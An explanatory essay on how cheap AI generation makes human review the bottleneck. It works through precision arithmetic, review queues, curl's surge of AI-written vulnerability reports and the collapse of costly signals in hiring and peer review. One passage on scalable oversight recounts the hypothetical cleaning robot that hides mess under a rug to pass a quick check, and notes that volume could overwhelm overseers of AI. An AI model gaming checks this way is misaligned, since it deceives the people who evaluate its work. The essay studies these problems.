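# Human judgment as the bottleneck when AI makes generation cheap

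## The basic arithmetic of review

Review is the step where someone decides whether work is good enough to publish, merge or act on. Journals, software projects and online platforms all depend on it, and they developed when making something usually took longer than checking it. AI has reversed this for a lot of work. A model can write a code change, a paper or a bug report in minutes, while a person may need hours to check whether it is right. Human judgment then becomes the bottleneck, because the supply of work grows much faster than the number of people able to assess it.

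The software project curl shows how this affects reviewers. Curl is a free program and library for moving data across the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars and televisions. When people report what they believe is a security hole in curl, Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, and a few colleagues have to work out whether the hole exists. On one Thursday in May 2026 they received 18 reports within 24 hours. Two years earlier, it had taken two months for 18 reports to arrive, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*.

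For every report, the reviewer has to verify the claim and judge how much it matters. If the vulnerability is real, the reviewer must also write a patch, trace when the bug entered the code and explain the problem to the public. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, described spending almost every day on this work. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, recorded that in September 2025 curl's security team had seven members and received three or four reports a week, each of which took them between hours and several days to assess. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, described a stretch that October of about ten reports a day, which took him most of a week to sort out. The team can't simply discard minor reports, because if curl refuses to register a real vulnerability in CVE, the public catalogue of such flaws, somebody else can appeal and get it registered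 anyway, as Stenberg (2026) pointed out in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*.

When work arrives faster than people can read it carefully, the quality of what gets through depends on a few quantities that people often confuse with one another. The number of reports alone doesn't determine that quality.

### Terms and a worked example

A *candidate* is an item submitted for acceptance, such as a code change, an answer, a paper or a post. The *judge* is the person, automated test suite or AI model that decides whether to accept it. The *base rate* is the share of incoming candidates that are good.

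A judge can reject good candidates or accept bad ones, so describing a judge's accuracy takes two numbers. The *true acceptance rate* is the share of good candidates that the judge accepts, and the *false acceptance rate* is the share of bad candidates accepted. *Precision*, the share of accepted candidates that are good, measures the quality of the accepted work.

Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 candidates, accepting 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. If 20% of the candidates are good, the judge accepts 180 good items and 80 bad ones, so precision, the share of accepted items that are good, is 69%. If only 2% are good, the same judge accepts 18 good items and 98 bad ones, and precision drops to 16%, even though the judge still decides correctly on 90% of the candidates.

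Write *b* for the base rate, *t* for the true acceptance rate and *f* for the false acceptance rate. Then

precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Review multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidates by *t*/*f*, which here is 9. A ratio of 1 to 4 among incoming candidates becomes 9 to 4 among accepted ones, and a ratio of 1 to 49 becomes 9 to 49. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) applies the same formula to scientific hypotheses and notes that when *t*/*f* equals 1, precision equals the base rate and acceptance carries no information. This happens when a judge accepts everything or decides by tossing a coin.

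Accepting only 10% of bad candidates does not mean that only 10% of accepted candidates are bad, though the two are easily confused. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which extends John Ioannidis's "Why Most Published Research Findings Are False" to generative AI, attributes this mistake to neglect of the base rate, which here is the share of all candidates that are bad. The error can be very large. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Its flags are right 95% of the time when half of the essays are AI-written, but only about 16% of the time when 1% are.

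*Coverage* is the probability that at least one of *N* candidates is good, whether or not a judge can pick it out. If each candidate independently has a chance *p* of being good, coverage is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, so at *p* = 2% a batch of 100 contains a good one 87% of the time. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured coverage on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems with automated tests that check whether a fix works. A coding model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each, and with 250 attempts it produced at least one working fix for 56%. If every problem had been equally hard, 250 attempts would have solved nearly all of them, so the chance of success must have varied enormously between problems. Coverage can be high while precision is low. The pile with 2% good candidates holds 20 good items, but a user who takes one at random from the accepted set will still probably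 get a bad one.

### What cheap generation changes

Cheap generation can change four inputs to this arithmetic: the number of candidates, the base rate, the judge's error rates, and how strongly producers select for candidates the judge will accept. The table varies the first three, starting from the case where 20% of candidates are good.

| Case | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
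| 1,000 candidates, 20% good | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 10,000 candidates, 20% good | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |
| 1,000 candidates, 2% good | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 1,000 candidates, 50% good | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 1,000 candidates, 20% good, judge accepts 30% of bad ones | 180 | 240 | 43% |

Volume alone doesn't change precision. If reviewers judge ten times as many candidates of the same quality with the same care, precision stays at 69%. But they accept ten times as many bad items, which matters when each one does its own damage, as a security hole does. Judging with the same care also takes ten times as many hours of reading, and once those hours run out, candidates queue or go through unread. In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), an economic model of AI and labor, the number of candidates can exceed human checking capacity even if AI output is no less reliable than before. That capacity can also change.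 In the model of *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the cost of reviewers' attention does not fall as production improves, but people supply more or less attention as the return to reviewing changes.

Most people expect the harm to be in the base rate, and there is a decent argument for this. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which kept out many people who had nothing to report. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that AI has weakened this rough filter without making verification easier to the same degree. Ma adds that better models may not restore the filter, because paper mills and careless authors can keep using worse ones. This fits *The Certainty Bound*, which defines the base rate as a property of the process that produces and selects candidates. Two journals whose submitters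 have the same AI models could still have quite different base rates, depending on who submits and why.

But the base rate can fall, as it did at curl before recovering. During 2025 and early 2026 the project received so many invented reports that it stopped paying rewards for valid ones on 1 February 2026. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and nearly all involved AI, but the share confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%, level with 2024 or slightly above it. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports these figures without separating two possible causes of the recovery, better models and the end of the payments. Better models seem to be the larger cause, since maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

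A higher base rate of valid reports did not lighten the reviewers' work. Reviewers can often reject an invented report as soon as they look for the function it names, but they have to work through a detailed and mostly correct one. In October, Stenberg (2026) told an audience of network engineers in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that higher-quality reports take more time.

The base rate also depends on what counts as good. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for security flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs at all. The last report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it described. The base rate was therefore 11% if only vulnerabilities counted as good, and 91% if any real defect did. Stenberg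 (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, adds that the project had recently adopted stricter criteria for calling something a vulnerability, so the 11% is not strictly comparable with the spring's 15–16%.

All such figures record the share of candidates the judge accepted, which equals the base rate only if the judge's errors happen to cancel. In the worked example with 2% good candidates, the judge accepts 116 of 1,000, and taking that 11.6% for the base rate would overstate it nearly sixfold. The curl numbers are probably much closer to the base rate, because several maintainers usually assess a report and, if it seems to have merit, run the code meant to reproduce the flaw, whereas a reviewer who skims and clicks "approve" does no such check.

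A reviewer's error rates can change even when the candidates don't. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical treatment of AI-driven discovery, allows for this by giving the verifier a new pair of acceptance rates in each round. A fixed test suite applies the same check to every candidate, but a human reviewer may tire, start to trust the machine that produced the work, or lose the surface cues that used to reveal bad work.

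Accepting bad candidates lowers precision more than missing good ones does, and the difference grows as good candidates become rarer. In the pile with 2% good candidates, accepting every good one instead of 90% of them would raise precision only from 16% to 17%, while cutting the false acceptance rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 65%. To get back to the original 69%, the judge would have to accept fewer than one in a hundred bad candidates, which is a severe standard for a human reader with a long queue.

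Selection against the judge is harder to put in a table. The 10% false acceptance rate applies to bad candidates produced without regard to who will judge them. A producer who can make hundreds of versions for almost nothing can try them on the judge, or on a stand-in, and submit whatever passes. The bad candidates that survive are disproportionately ones this judge gets wrong, so the false acceptance rate among them may be far above 10%, even though the judge is as careful as before. The simplest form of this selection is *best-of-N*, which means producing *N* candidates and keeping the one the judge scores highest. It need not be harmful, because more attempts also raise coverage. *Large Language Monkeys* found that higher coverage led directly to better results on coding problems and formal proofs, where a program can reliably check the answer. Applying that finding to a person reading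 prose requires further argument.

### Where the concern comes from

The economist Herbert Simon described the general problem in a 1971 essay, which the blog Conversable Economist (2015) excerpts at length. A world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, he observed, and information likewise uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so they bear most of the burden. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes another of Simon's examples, a foreign office whose teletype machines fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The office replaced them with much faster line printers, apparently without asking whether its officials could read any faster.

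AI safety researchers met the same shortage in training models. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that cleans offices. Its designers want to reward it for how happy a user would be after inspecting the room for hours, but that would take too long for every training example. They use a quicker check instead, such as whether any dirt is visible, which the robot can pass by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper called the problem of making limited human judgment go far enough *scalable oversight*. Later work used the term mainly for supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that volume could overwhelm human overseers long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand, and they know of no literature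 on scaling human oversight to volumes that large. Curl's maintainers are already close to that situation. They can understand the reports, but on 5 December 2026, with a release due in four days, they postponed all 25 new findings from OSS-Scanner until after the release, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, told subscribers.

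## What happens when candidates outnumber review hours

When curl's maintainers postponed findings, those findings joined a queue. Queueing theory shows that delays become serious well before reviewers run out of hours.

### How a review queue builds up

A reviewer who can handle 20 candidates in an eight-hour day spends an average of 24 minutes on each. If candidates arrived at even intervals and each took exactly 24 minutes, 20 could arrive every day and none would wait. But candidates arrive in clumps, and some take much longer to review than others. In a quiet hour the reviewer runs out of work and can't save the idle time for the next busy hour.

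The standard model treats both arrivals and review times as random. The mean time from a candidate's arrival to the reviewer's decision is then

mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals),

with both rates per day. Multiplying this by the arrival rate gives the average number of candidates that are waiting or under review.

| Arrivals per day (capacity 20) | Mean time in the system | Candidates in the system |
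|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 day | 1 |
| 15 | 0.2 day | 3 |
| 19 | 1 day | 19 |
| 19.9 | 10 days | 199 |
| 20 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

For a reviewer who can handle 20 candidates a day, going from 10 arrivals a day to 19 nearly doubles the work but makes each candidate take ten times as long to get from arrival to the end of review. At 25 a day the backlog grows by five candidates daily, so after 100 days 500 are waiting, which is 25 days of work even if nothing else arrives. If the load doubles from 10 a day, as it did at a software company discussed later, the queue never reaches a stable length, even though the reviewer seemed to have plenty of time before.

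*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies a more general version of this formula to people who check AI output. In that version, the wait also depends on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly 24 minutes, the average wait before review starts would be half as long as in the standard model. If the variance of review times were three times what the standard model assumes, the wait would double, even with the same average review time. This matters for work like reviewing curl's security reports, which take anywhere from hours to several days.

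Both versions assume that people keep submitting at the same rate and reviewers keep working at the same speed, however long the queue gets. In practice, reviewers who can't keep up take steps to reduce the backlog.

### What an overloaded reviewer can do

Suppose the same reviewer now receives 100 candidates a day, 20 of them good, and still has time for 20 full reviews. As in the earlier example, the reviewer accepts 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones after a full review. A quick review takes a fifth of the time, and after one the reviewer accepts 80% of good candidates and 30% of bad ones. All these rates are illustrative assumptions.

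| Policy | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully review 20 at random, accept none of the rest | 3.6 | 1.6 | 69% |
| Quickly review all 100 | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| Fully review 20 at random, wave the other 80 through | 19.6 | 65.6 | 23% |

Reviewing a few candidates carefully keeps precision unchanged but misses 82% of the good ones. Quick review finds more than four times as many good candidates but accepts more bad ones than good. Accepting the rest without review lowers precision almost to the base rate of 20%.

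The best choice depends on how much harm a bad acceptance does. If each good acceptance adds one point and each bad one subtracts more than about 0.55, careful review of 20 gives the best total of the three. Quick review is best between about 0.09 and 0.55, and accepting the rest without review is best below that. Above 2.25, even careful review does more harm than good, and the reviewer should accept nothing. Quick review would probably be enough for a recipe site, but not for a project like curl, where one bad change could expose billions of installations.

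Careful review also leaves 80 candidates a day that somebody has to refuse or keep waiting. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes limiting submissions to patent offices, courts and journals. It proves that if submissions grow at a compound rate while the cap on reviewers' hours stays fixed, the backlog stays bounded only if the share admitted to review falls towards zero. Unless an institution in that position openly decides who goes without review, the wait grows or reviewers start checking less.

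Reviewers can have good reason to check less. In the model of Bartolucci and Vivo, a reviewer glances at an AI draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it only if that chance exceeds a threshold:

threshold = cost of reviewer time / (harm from a missed error × effectiveness of checking).

Checking a draft takes reviewer time and delays everything else in the queue, so the chance of error that justifies a check rises as the queue gets longer. In one worked case, a shift towards riskier drafts raised this threshold from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer then passed drafts with nearly a one-in-three chance of error without checking them. The model includes no tiredness or carelessness, and the reviewer skipped these checks because the time and delay outweighed the benefit.

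The parameters in that case are invented, but some evidence suggests that time pressure shifts human judges in the same direction. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more, and the patents they granted were less valid on average.

### Three formal models

Other researchers have modeled the shortage of checking and reached much gloomier conclusions. The three models below are theoretical, and none uses parameters estimated from data, so it matters which assumptions produce their conclusions.

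Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task in an economy. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows. The cost of verifying the result is

verification cost = expert wage × feedback time / expert experience,

where feedback time is how long a mistake takes to show itself. A compiler error appears in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to reveal itself. Firms automate a task when a machine costs less than a person, and they can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than some budget. More computing power lowers the cost of automation and leaves the cost of verification alone, so more and more tasks become cheap to automate while remaining too expensive to check.

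That much follows from holding wages, budgets and experience fixed. The conclusion that firms will then use unverified output also requires assuming that they bear almost none of the harm when it fails. Catalini and colleagues only sketch this part, leaving the full treatment to a later version. In their sketch, a firm that does pay for failures spends more on verification as it deploys more AI. Unverified deployment is profitable mainly because others pay for the failures, and a change in liability law could alter that without any change in technology.

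They also expect people's ability to verify to shrink, because people become experts by doing routine work, which AI is taking over. In their core model, halving the time people spend on such work eventually halves their experience and doubles the cost of verification, unless they practise in some other way. But the equation leaves out any experience people gain from reviewing. If checking AI output teaches them even some of what doing the work did, the decline would be smaller.

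Cost per task is also not the same thing as a queue. In the core model, verifying a task costs the same whether ten others are waiting or ten thousand. *NOVA*, the mathematical treatment of AI-driven discovery mentioned earlier, comes closer to the reviewer's problem because it includes a fixed budget for each round of work. As long as duplicates are rare,

expected discoveries ≈ budget / (generation cost + checking cost) × true acceptance rate × share of candidates that are good and new.

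If a process has 480 minutes and each candidate takes one minute to generate and 24 to check, it can generate and check 19 candidates. Reducing generation time to zero raises that to 20, while halving the checking time instead raises it to 36. If 20% of candidates are good and new and the true acceptance rate is 90%, 20 checks yield an expected 3.6 discoveries, the same as careful review produced above.

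The yield falls as discovery proceeds. The easy finds come first, so later candidates increasingly repeat earlier finds, and a smaller share are both good and new. If that share drops from 20% to 2%, the judge must cut the false acceptance rate to about a tenth of its previous level to maintain precision, as in the earlier example. *NOVA* calls this the contamination trap. If false acceptances fall only in proportion to the time spent on each check, every check must take ten times as long. The budget then covers two candidates a day instead of 20, each a tenth as likely to be a new discovery, and the expected yield falls from 3.6 discoveries a day to one every four weeks.

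The limit applies when the judge checks every candidate the system generates. If a quick first sort doubled the share of new, good candidates among the 20 that reach the judge, it would double the discoveries without adding any checking time. According to *NOVA*, the best split between generating and checking depends on how well such a ranking works, but the paper offers no general formula for that split.

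Neither model deals with how submitters react when they know that reviewers are overwhelmed. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, make this their main subject. They suppose that reviewers verify a share *q* of papers, equal to capacity divided by load or to 1 if capacity is sufficient, and judge the rest by easier signals such as benchmark scores and polished writing. An author divides one unit of effort between real research and polish. Research pays off either way, with diminishing returns, while polish pays only when nobody verifies the paper. The author gives up research entirely when

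(1 − *q*) × return on polish ≥ return on the first bit of research.

Suppose the first bit of research earns 1 per unit of effort, and polish earns 1.5 in papers that nobody verifies. If reviewers verify half of all papers, polish earns 0.75 on average and some research is still worthwhile. If they can verify only 20 papers out of 100, polish earns 1.2 on average and a purely self-interested author does no research. This result doesn't depend on the venue's past accuracy, so such authors could lose their incentive to do research for a respected conference while its published papers still looked fine.

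This collapse depends on several conditions. Polish must be able to raise a paper's score more than the first bit of research does, or researchers will keep doing some research even if nobody verifies anything. The model's only penalty for getting caught is losing the score that polish would have added, and the researchers it describes care only about their scores. The equation omits other reasons to do research, such as worry about a retraction or the wish to be right. The paper calls collapse "a mathematical inevitability" only for the case where verification capacity stays static while claims and the ease of imitation grow exponentially.

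The same paper's formula for how closely review scores track the true value of submissions probably understates the damage from unverified review. The formula gives every submission a blend of a verified score and a superficial one, but in the process the paper describes, reviewers verify some submissions and judge the others superficially. If reviewers verify half the submissions and the errors in superficial scores have four times the variance of true quality, the formula gives a correlation of 0.71 between score and quality. If each submission instead gets only one kind of score, the correlation is 0.58. The paper's collapse condition doesn't depend on this formula.

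### Can review capacity keep up?

All three models treat capacity as fixed, but institutions can hire reviewers, give them better tools, or ask for submissions that are easier to check. Naito works out how much these measures help when load grows at a compound rate. The table applies that analysis to a reviewing team that starts with twice the capacity it needs and faces load growing by 30% a year.

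| Growth in capacity | Years until load exceeds capacity |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 |
| A tenth of the original capacity added every year | 3.9 |
| 20% a year, compounding | 8.7 |
| 30% a year or more, compounding | never |

Doubling the team once delays the overload by another 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in load delays it by only 11.4 years. Steady hiring therefore eventually falls behind compound growth, and it is hard to increase the number of trained reviewers by 30% every year.

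But the load may not keep compounding. Naito cites a study in which authors who adopted language models produced 24% to 89% more preprints, depending on their field and background, and a month in which patent applications in Japan reached 2.7 times the previous month's number. Those are jumps, which an institution can meet with a single large increase in staff. The rise in reports at curl looks more like sustained growth, but that is evidence from only one project. Naito calls the central constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis.

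Tools help only if they save human attention over the whole job, including later repairs. Bartolucci and Vivo compare tasks that take an hour by hand with AI-drafted ones that take half an hour to check, plus a long correction in the 15% of cases where an error slips through. The AI-drafted tasks average 51 minutes of human time. With these illustrative figures, a team 10% over capacity would have to hand about 61% of its tasks to the AI to stop the queue growing, and a team 20% over capacity could not stop it even by handing over all of them. For a lightly loaded team that receives one task every two hours, using AI would increase the average wait from 33 minutes to 42, because the occasional long correction delays every task behind it.

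Still, modest gains in capacity can matter a lot when a queue is near its limit. If each review took 20% less time, the reviewer who handles 20 candidates a day could handle 25. With 19 arrivals a day, the mean time in the system would fall from a full day to a sixth of a day. Incentives can shift as sharply. In the peer-review example, halving the effort of verification would let reviewers verify 40% of papers instead of 20%. This would cut the average return on polish from 1.2 to 0.9 and make some research worthwhile again. AI reviewers might provide part of that capacity, with complications discussed later.

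Better submissions can also save reviewers' time, but curl found that greater accuracy alone was not enough. Ma proposes that authors make checking easier by attaching a "blueprint" to each paper, a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. Each reviewer now has to reconstruct these links from the prose, but an author could record them once for everyone. Ma has built a prototype and expects blueprints to help reviewers judge whether a claim holds up, but not whether it is new or important. Making a blueprint also takes expert judgment. An AI could presumably produce a convincing but wrong one in seconds, and a reviewer would then have to check the blueprint as well as the paper.

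## When polish stops being a sign of quality

Unlike the overloaded reviewer in the last section, who picked 20 candidates at random for careful reading, real reviewers usually skim the pile for whatever looks like serious work, such as a paper in fluent prose, a cover letter that responds to the job advert, or a detailed bug report. A model of peer review by You and colleagues includes this habit, which is also common in hiring. The economist Anaïs Galdin said in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that an employer on Freelancer.com, a site for hiring people for short online jobs, may get around 60 applications within a few minutes. Few people would read 60 applications closely to fill a $100 job.

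### Why the shortcut worked

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 why such shortcuts can work. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but can see whether the applicant has done something that takes effort. The employer can learn about ability from this if the task takes able applicants less effort than it takes others. Economists call this *costly signaling*.

Suppose a tailored letter is worth $5 to an applicant in better chances of getting the job. A good programmer understands the advert at once and writes the letter in $2 worth of time. A weak programmer would need $8 worth of time to work out what the employer wants. Only the good programmer sends one, so the employer can choose by the letter even if nothing in it is useful. If AI writes the letter for ten cents, both applicants send one and the employer learns nothing from it. The letter distinguishes the applicants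 only when it costs them different amounts. If it cost both of them $4, both would send one and the employer would still learn nothing. Ma makes a similar point about science, where the effort of writing a paper at all used to be a sign of seriousness.

Losing a sign like this does a different kind of harm than receiving more candidates. Suppose the same reviewer receives 100 candidates a day, 20 of them good, and has time for 20 full reviews, which accept 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. Suppose also that 80% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones show some sign of effort, and the reviewer reads only candidates that show it. Half of the candidates with that sign are good.

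| Case | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Precision | Good candidates missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 candidates, sign works | 9 | 1 | 90% | 55% |
| 1,000 candidates, sign works | 9 | 1 | 90% | 96% |
| 100 candidates, all carry the sign | 3.6 | 1.6 | 69% | 82% |
| 1,000 candidates, all carry the sign | 3.6 | 1.6 | 69% | 98% |

Extra volume makes the reviewer miss more good candidates, but the accepted work stays as good as before. If polish stops predicting quality, the accepted work gets worse even with no extra candidates. To distinguish these effects in real data, a researcher needs to know how many candidates came in, whether polish still predicts quality, and ideally how the accepted candidates turned out.

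### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com with budgets of $30 to $250, which attracted 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application consisted of a price and a short written proposal. They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they engaged with the particular job. A proposal got no points for tailoring if the worker had sent almost the same text elsewhere. The site's click records also showed how long workers took to apply after opening an advert.

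Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26. Employers had good reason to value higher-scoring proposals, because workers hired with them were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Proposals also tended to score higher when workers spent longer on them than they usually did. The average application took only about a minute and a half, so even a little effort was enough to make a proposal a useful sign of quality.

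By mid-2024 a standard deviation in the score was worth only about $15, and the score no longer predicted whether a job would end with a five-star rating. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted this, but employers can't see how long a worker spent. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the ones that took longer scored lower. Scores varied more than before, but employers could learn much less from the differences.

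The paper also estimates that workers in the top fifth for ability would get hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a simulation of the pre-ChatGPT market that assumes proposals take no effort to write and carry no information. In the real market, proposals kept some of their influence. Even in the simulation, most of the loss falls on workers. Employers as a group lose almost nothing, because they pay 5% lower wages for the weaker workers they hire.

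The number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63 over the same period. An employer with twice as many applications may read each one less carefully, so higher volume could explain some of the drop from $26 to $15.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) largely avoids this problem. It covers 5.8 million applications on the same site between January and September 2023. In April the site launched a tool that wrote tailored letters for members on its more expensive plans. Applications did not increase much, perhaps because the site caps how many each worker can send. Even so, the link between a tailored letter and an employer's reply weakened by 52%. It weakened by 36% even for letters written without the tool. Some workers may have used ChatGPT instead, but those who still wrote their own letters probably got less credit for them too.

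Employers instead gave 22% more weight to a worker's reputation score, which summarizes past jobs and reviews, when they chose whom to contact. The share of jobs filled, the share completed and the wages paid showed no clear change over the following five months. Reviews seem to have replaced much of the information the letters no longer provided, though completion is a coarse measure and could hold steady even if employers hired somewhat weaker workers.

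Reviewers can still judge fairly well when one sign of quality loses much of its value. In experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4–9%, according to Columbia Business School. The 52% figure is much larger, but it measures how much one sign counted, not the evaluators' overall judgment.

Workers also still put some effort into the letters. They sent more than three-quarters of the tool's drafts within a minute, but Cui and colleagues found that the same worker won jobs more often with drafts they had spent longer editing. This correlation doesn't show that the editing helped, since people may spend more time on applications for jobs that suit them.

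### Complex prose in scientific papers

Scientists similarly take sophisticated prose as a sign of quality, because careful researchers have tended to write that way. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, the study that found the 24% to 89% rise in preprints mentioned earlier, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this shortcut still works. They ran a detector on the abstracts of preprints posted since 2023 to identify those a language model had probably helped write, and measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length. They used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for quality.

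Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The pattern held in three preprint archives and in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a major machine-learning conference.

Costly signaling explains why complex prose would stop predicting quality once everyone can produce it, but it doesn't obviously explain why complex prose would predict lower quality. Perhaps authors with the least to report leave most of the writing to the model. Reviewers may also recognize machine prose and mark it down. The study can't separate these explanations, because both of its measures of quality depend on reviewers' decisions. For the same reason, it can't show that AI prose fooled the reviewers, who gave lower scores to AI-assisted papers with more complex prose. The danger is greater for an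 editor who skims for complex writing to decide which papers get a full review, because among AI-assisted papers, that editor would tend to pick the ones reviewers liked least.

Automated reviewers may be easier to impress than human ones. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite papers in more or less confident language. AI reviewers consistently rewarded the more confident wording, whatever the scientific content. This result is about automated judges, and people may respond differently.

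### Proofs without understanding

In theoretical computer science, progress on an important open problem used to be a much stronger sign of quality than good prose, because anyone who made it almost certainly understood the problem. AI has now made it much easier to write a paper that makes such progress without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it, according to *Explaining the New Policies* from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences.

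A paper like this may be entirely correct, but readers can no longer infer from it that its authors understand the work. That matters for STOC because researchers go there to learn from one another, and a talk is not much use if the speaker can't answer basic questions.

STOC also has more submissions to review. It received about 800 in each of the two previous years. For 2027, its committee of 99 researchers thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable expectation, and STOC's public list has 1,665. ICLR went from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in a year. The STOC committee also expected more mediocre papers, because people who know the field usually hold back work that falls short of STOC's standard, but newcomers may not know it.

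The committee responded with several experimental rules. For 2027, STOC allows each author at most five papers, requires authors to post their papers publicly before the deadline, and no longer hides their names from reviewers. The committee hopes that public posting will discourage rushed drafts. Posting also lets reviewers use AI models without breaching confidentiality.

The most unusual rule, in STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, requires every paper to have a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author appears on screen and explains the main ideas. Authors may use AI to prepare slides, but a person has to give the talk. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

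The video is a new signal that takes effort to produce. Someone who understands a proof can probably explain it in an afternoon, while someone who doesn't must learn it first or read out a script that an AI wrote. The script is the weak point because a recording can't take questions, and the committee was originally worried about authors who couldn't answer them. Watching all 1,665 videos once would also take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each committee member, and the instructions don't require anyone to watch them.

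Submissions doubled despite these rules, though they might have grown even more without them. The count alone can't show whether the average paper got worse. Authors will hear the committee's decisions on 1 February 2027. Even a lower acceptance rate wouldn't show that quality fell, because a conference with limited space may have to reject more good papers when submissions double.

### Curl's reports got better, and the work grew

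The evidence from curl is clearer because its maintainers investigate the reports and record what they find. Writing a detailed security report used to require hours of studying the code, so the detail suggested that the reporter had found something. The invented AI-written reports that surged in 2025 were also detailed. Because the maintainers checked reports instead of trusting the detail, losing this sign slowed their work more than it reduced their accuracy.

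The reports improved during 2026, as the April figures and the November findings from Anthropic's scanner showed, but they also arrived faster than in 2025. Much of the harm at curl in 2025 came from false reports that looked credible, but by late 2026 most of it came from the volume of reports, since the typical one described something real. A detailed report was again a fair sign of a defect, though a poor guide to whether the defect was a security hole, which is what the maintainers most need to know.

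### The people the old signs shut out

There is a good case that some of these signs were poor guides to quality even before AI. A sign works well when the effort it takes depends on the quality the reviewer cares about. Writing fluent English takes far more effort for an excellent chemist who learned it as an adult than for a mediocre one who grew up speaking it. In the example with 20 good candidates, the reviewer never read four of them because they lacked the sign. AI would give those four a chance of being read.

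Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that on bioRxiv, an archive of biology preprints, authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia posted 89% more papers after they began using AI, compared with 40% more for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Names are only a rough guide to a person's first language, and more papers need not mean more good ones, but the gap suggests that writing in English had been holding people back. On Freelancer.com, access to an AI tool also helped most the workers whose letters had been the least tailored.

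A better cover letter doesn't necessarily improve an applicant's chances. *Labor market signals* (2026) describes two field experiments in which AI improved weaker applicants' letters the most but didn't win them more interviews. Most of the improvements were in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. The old penalty for unpolished writing may also have been smaller than it seems, at least in some markets. Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, employers valued tailoring but put no detectable value on a group of more general qualities that included clear English and a professional tone.

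People who write poorly benefit only if reviewers replace polish with a fairer sign of quality. On Freelancer.com, employers turned to reputation, which newcomers lack. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on famous names and institutions. ICLR 2027 allows one submission from an author who has never published at a major conference in the field, and up to 20 from others. A talented outsider could escape the penalty for poor English and still lose out for having no track record. The penalty for poor English may also return, because recruiters in the field experiments who learned that applicants were using AI valued good human-written letters more.

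## How accuracy falls over long runs of review

Once polish no longer separates good work from bad, reviewers have to read more candidates closely. The worked examples so far used the same 10% false acceptance rate for the first candidate of the day and the last. Most people would expect that rate to rise with fatigue, a loose name for at least three effects. People get worse at detecting defects the longer they keep watch. They miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare, even if they have only just started. They also tend to give less care to items late in a list. Rest may help with the first effect, but it won't help with the second, which depends on how rare defects are.

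### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025). He had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump, for more than two hours at a time. They missed more jumps as time went on, and the increase was clear after the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, while urging people to pay attention did nothing.

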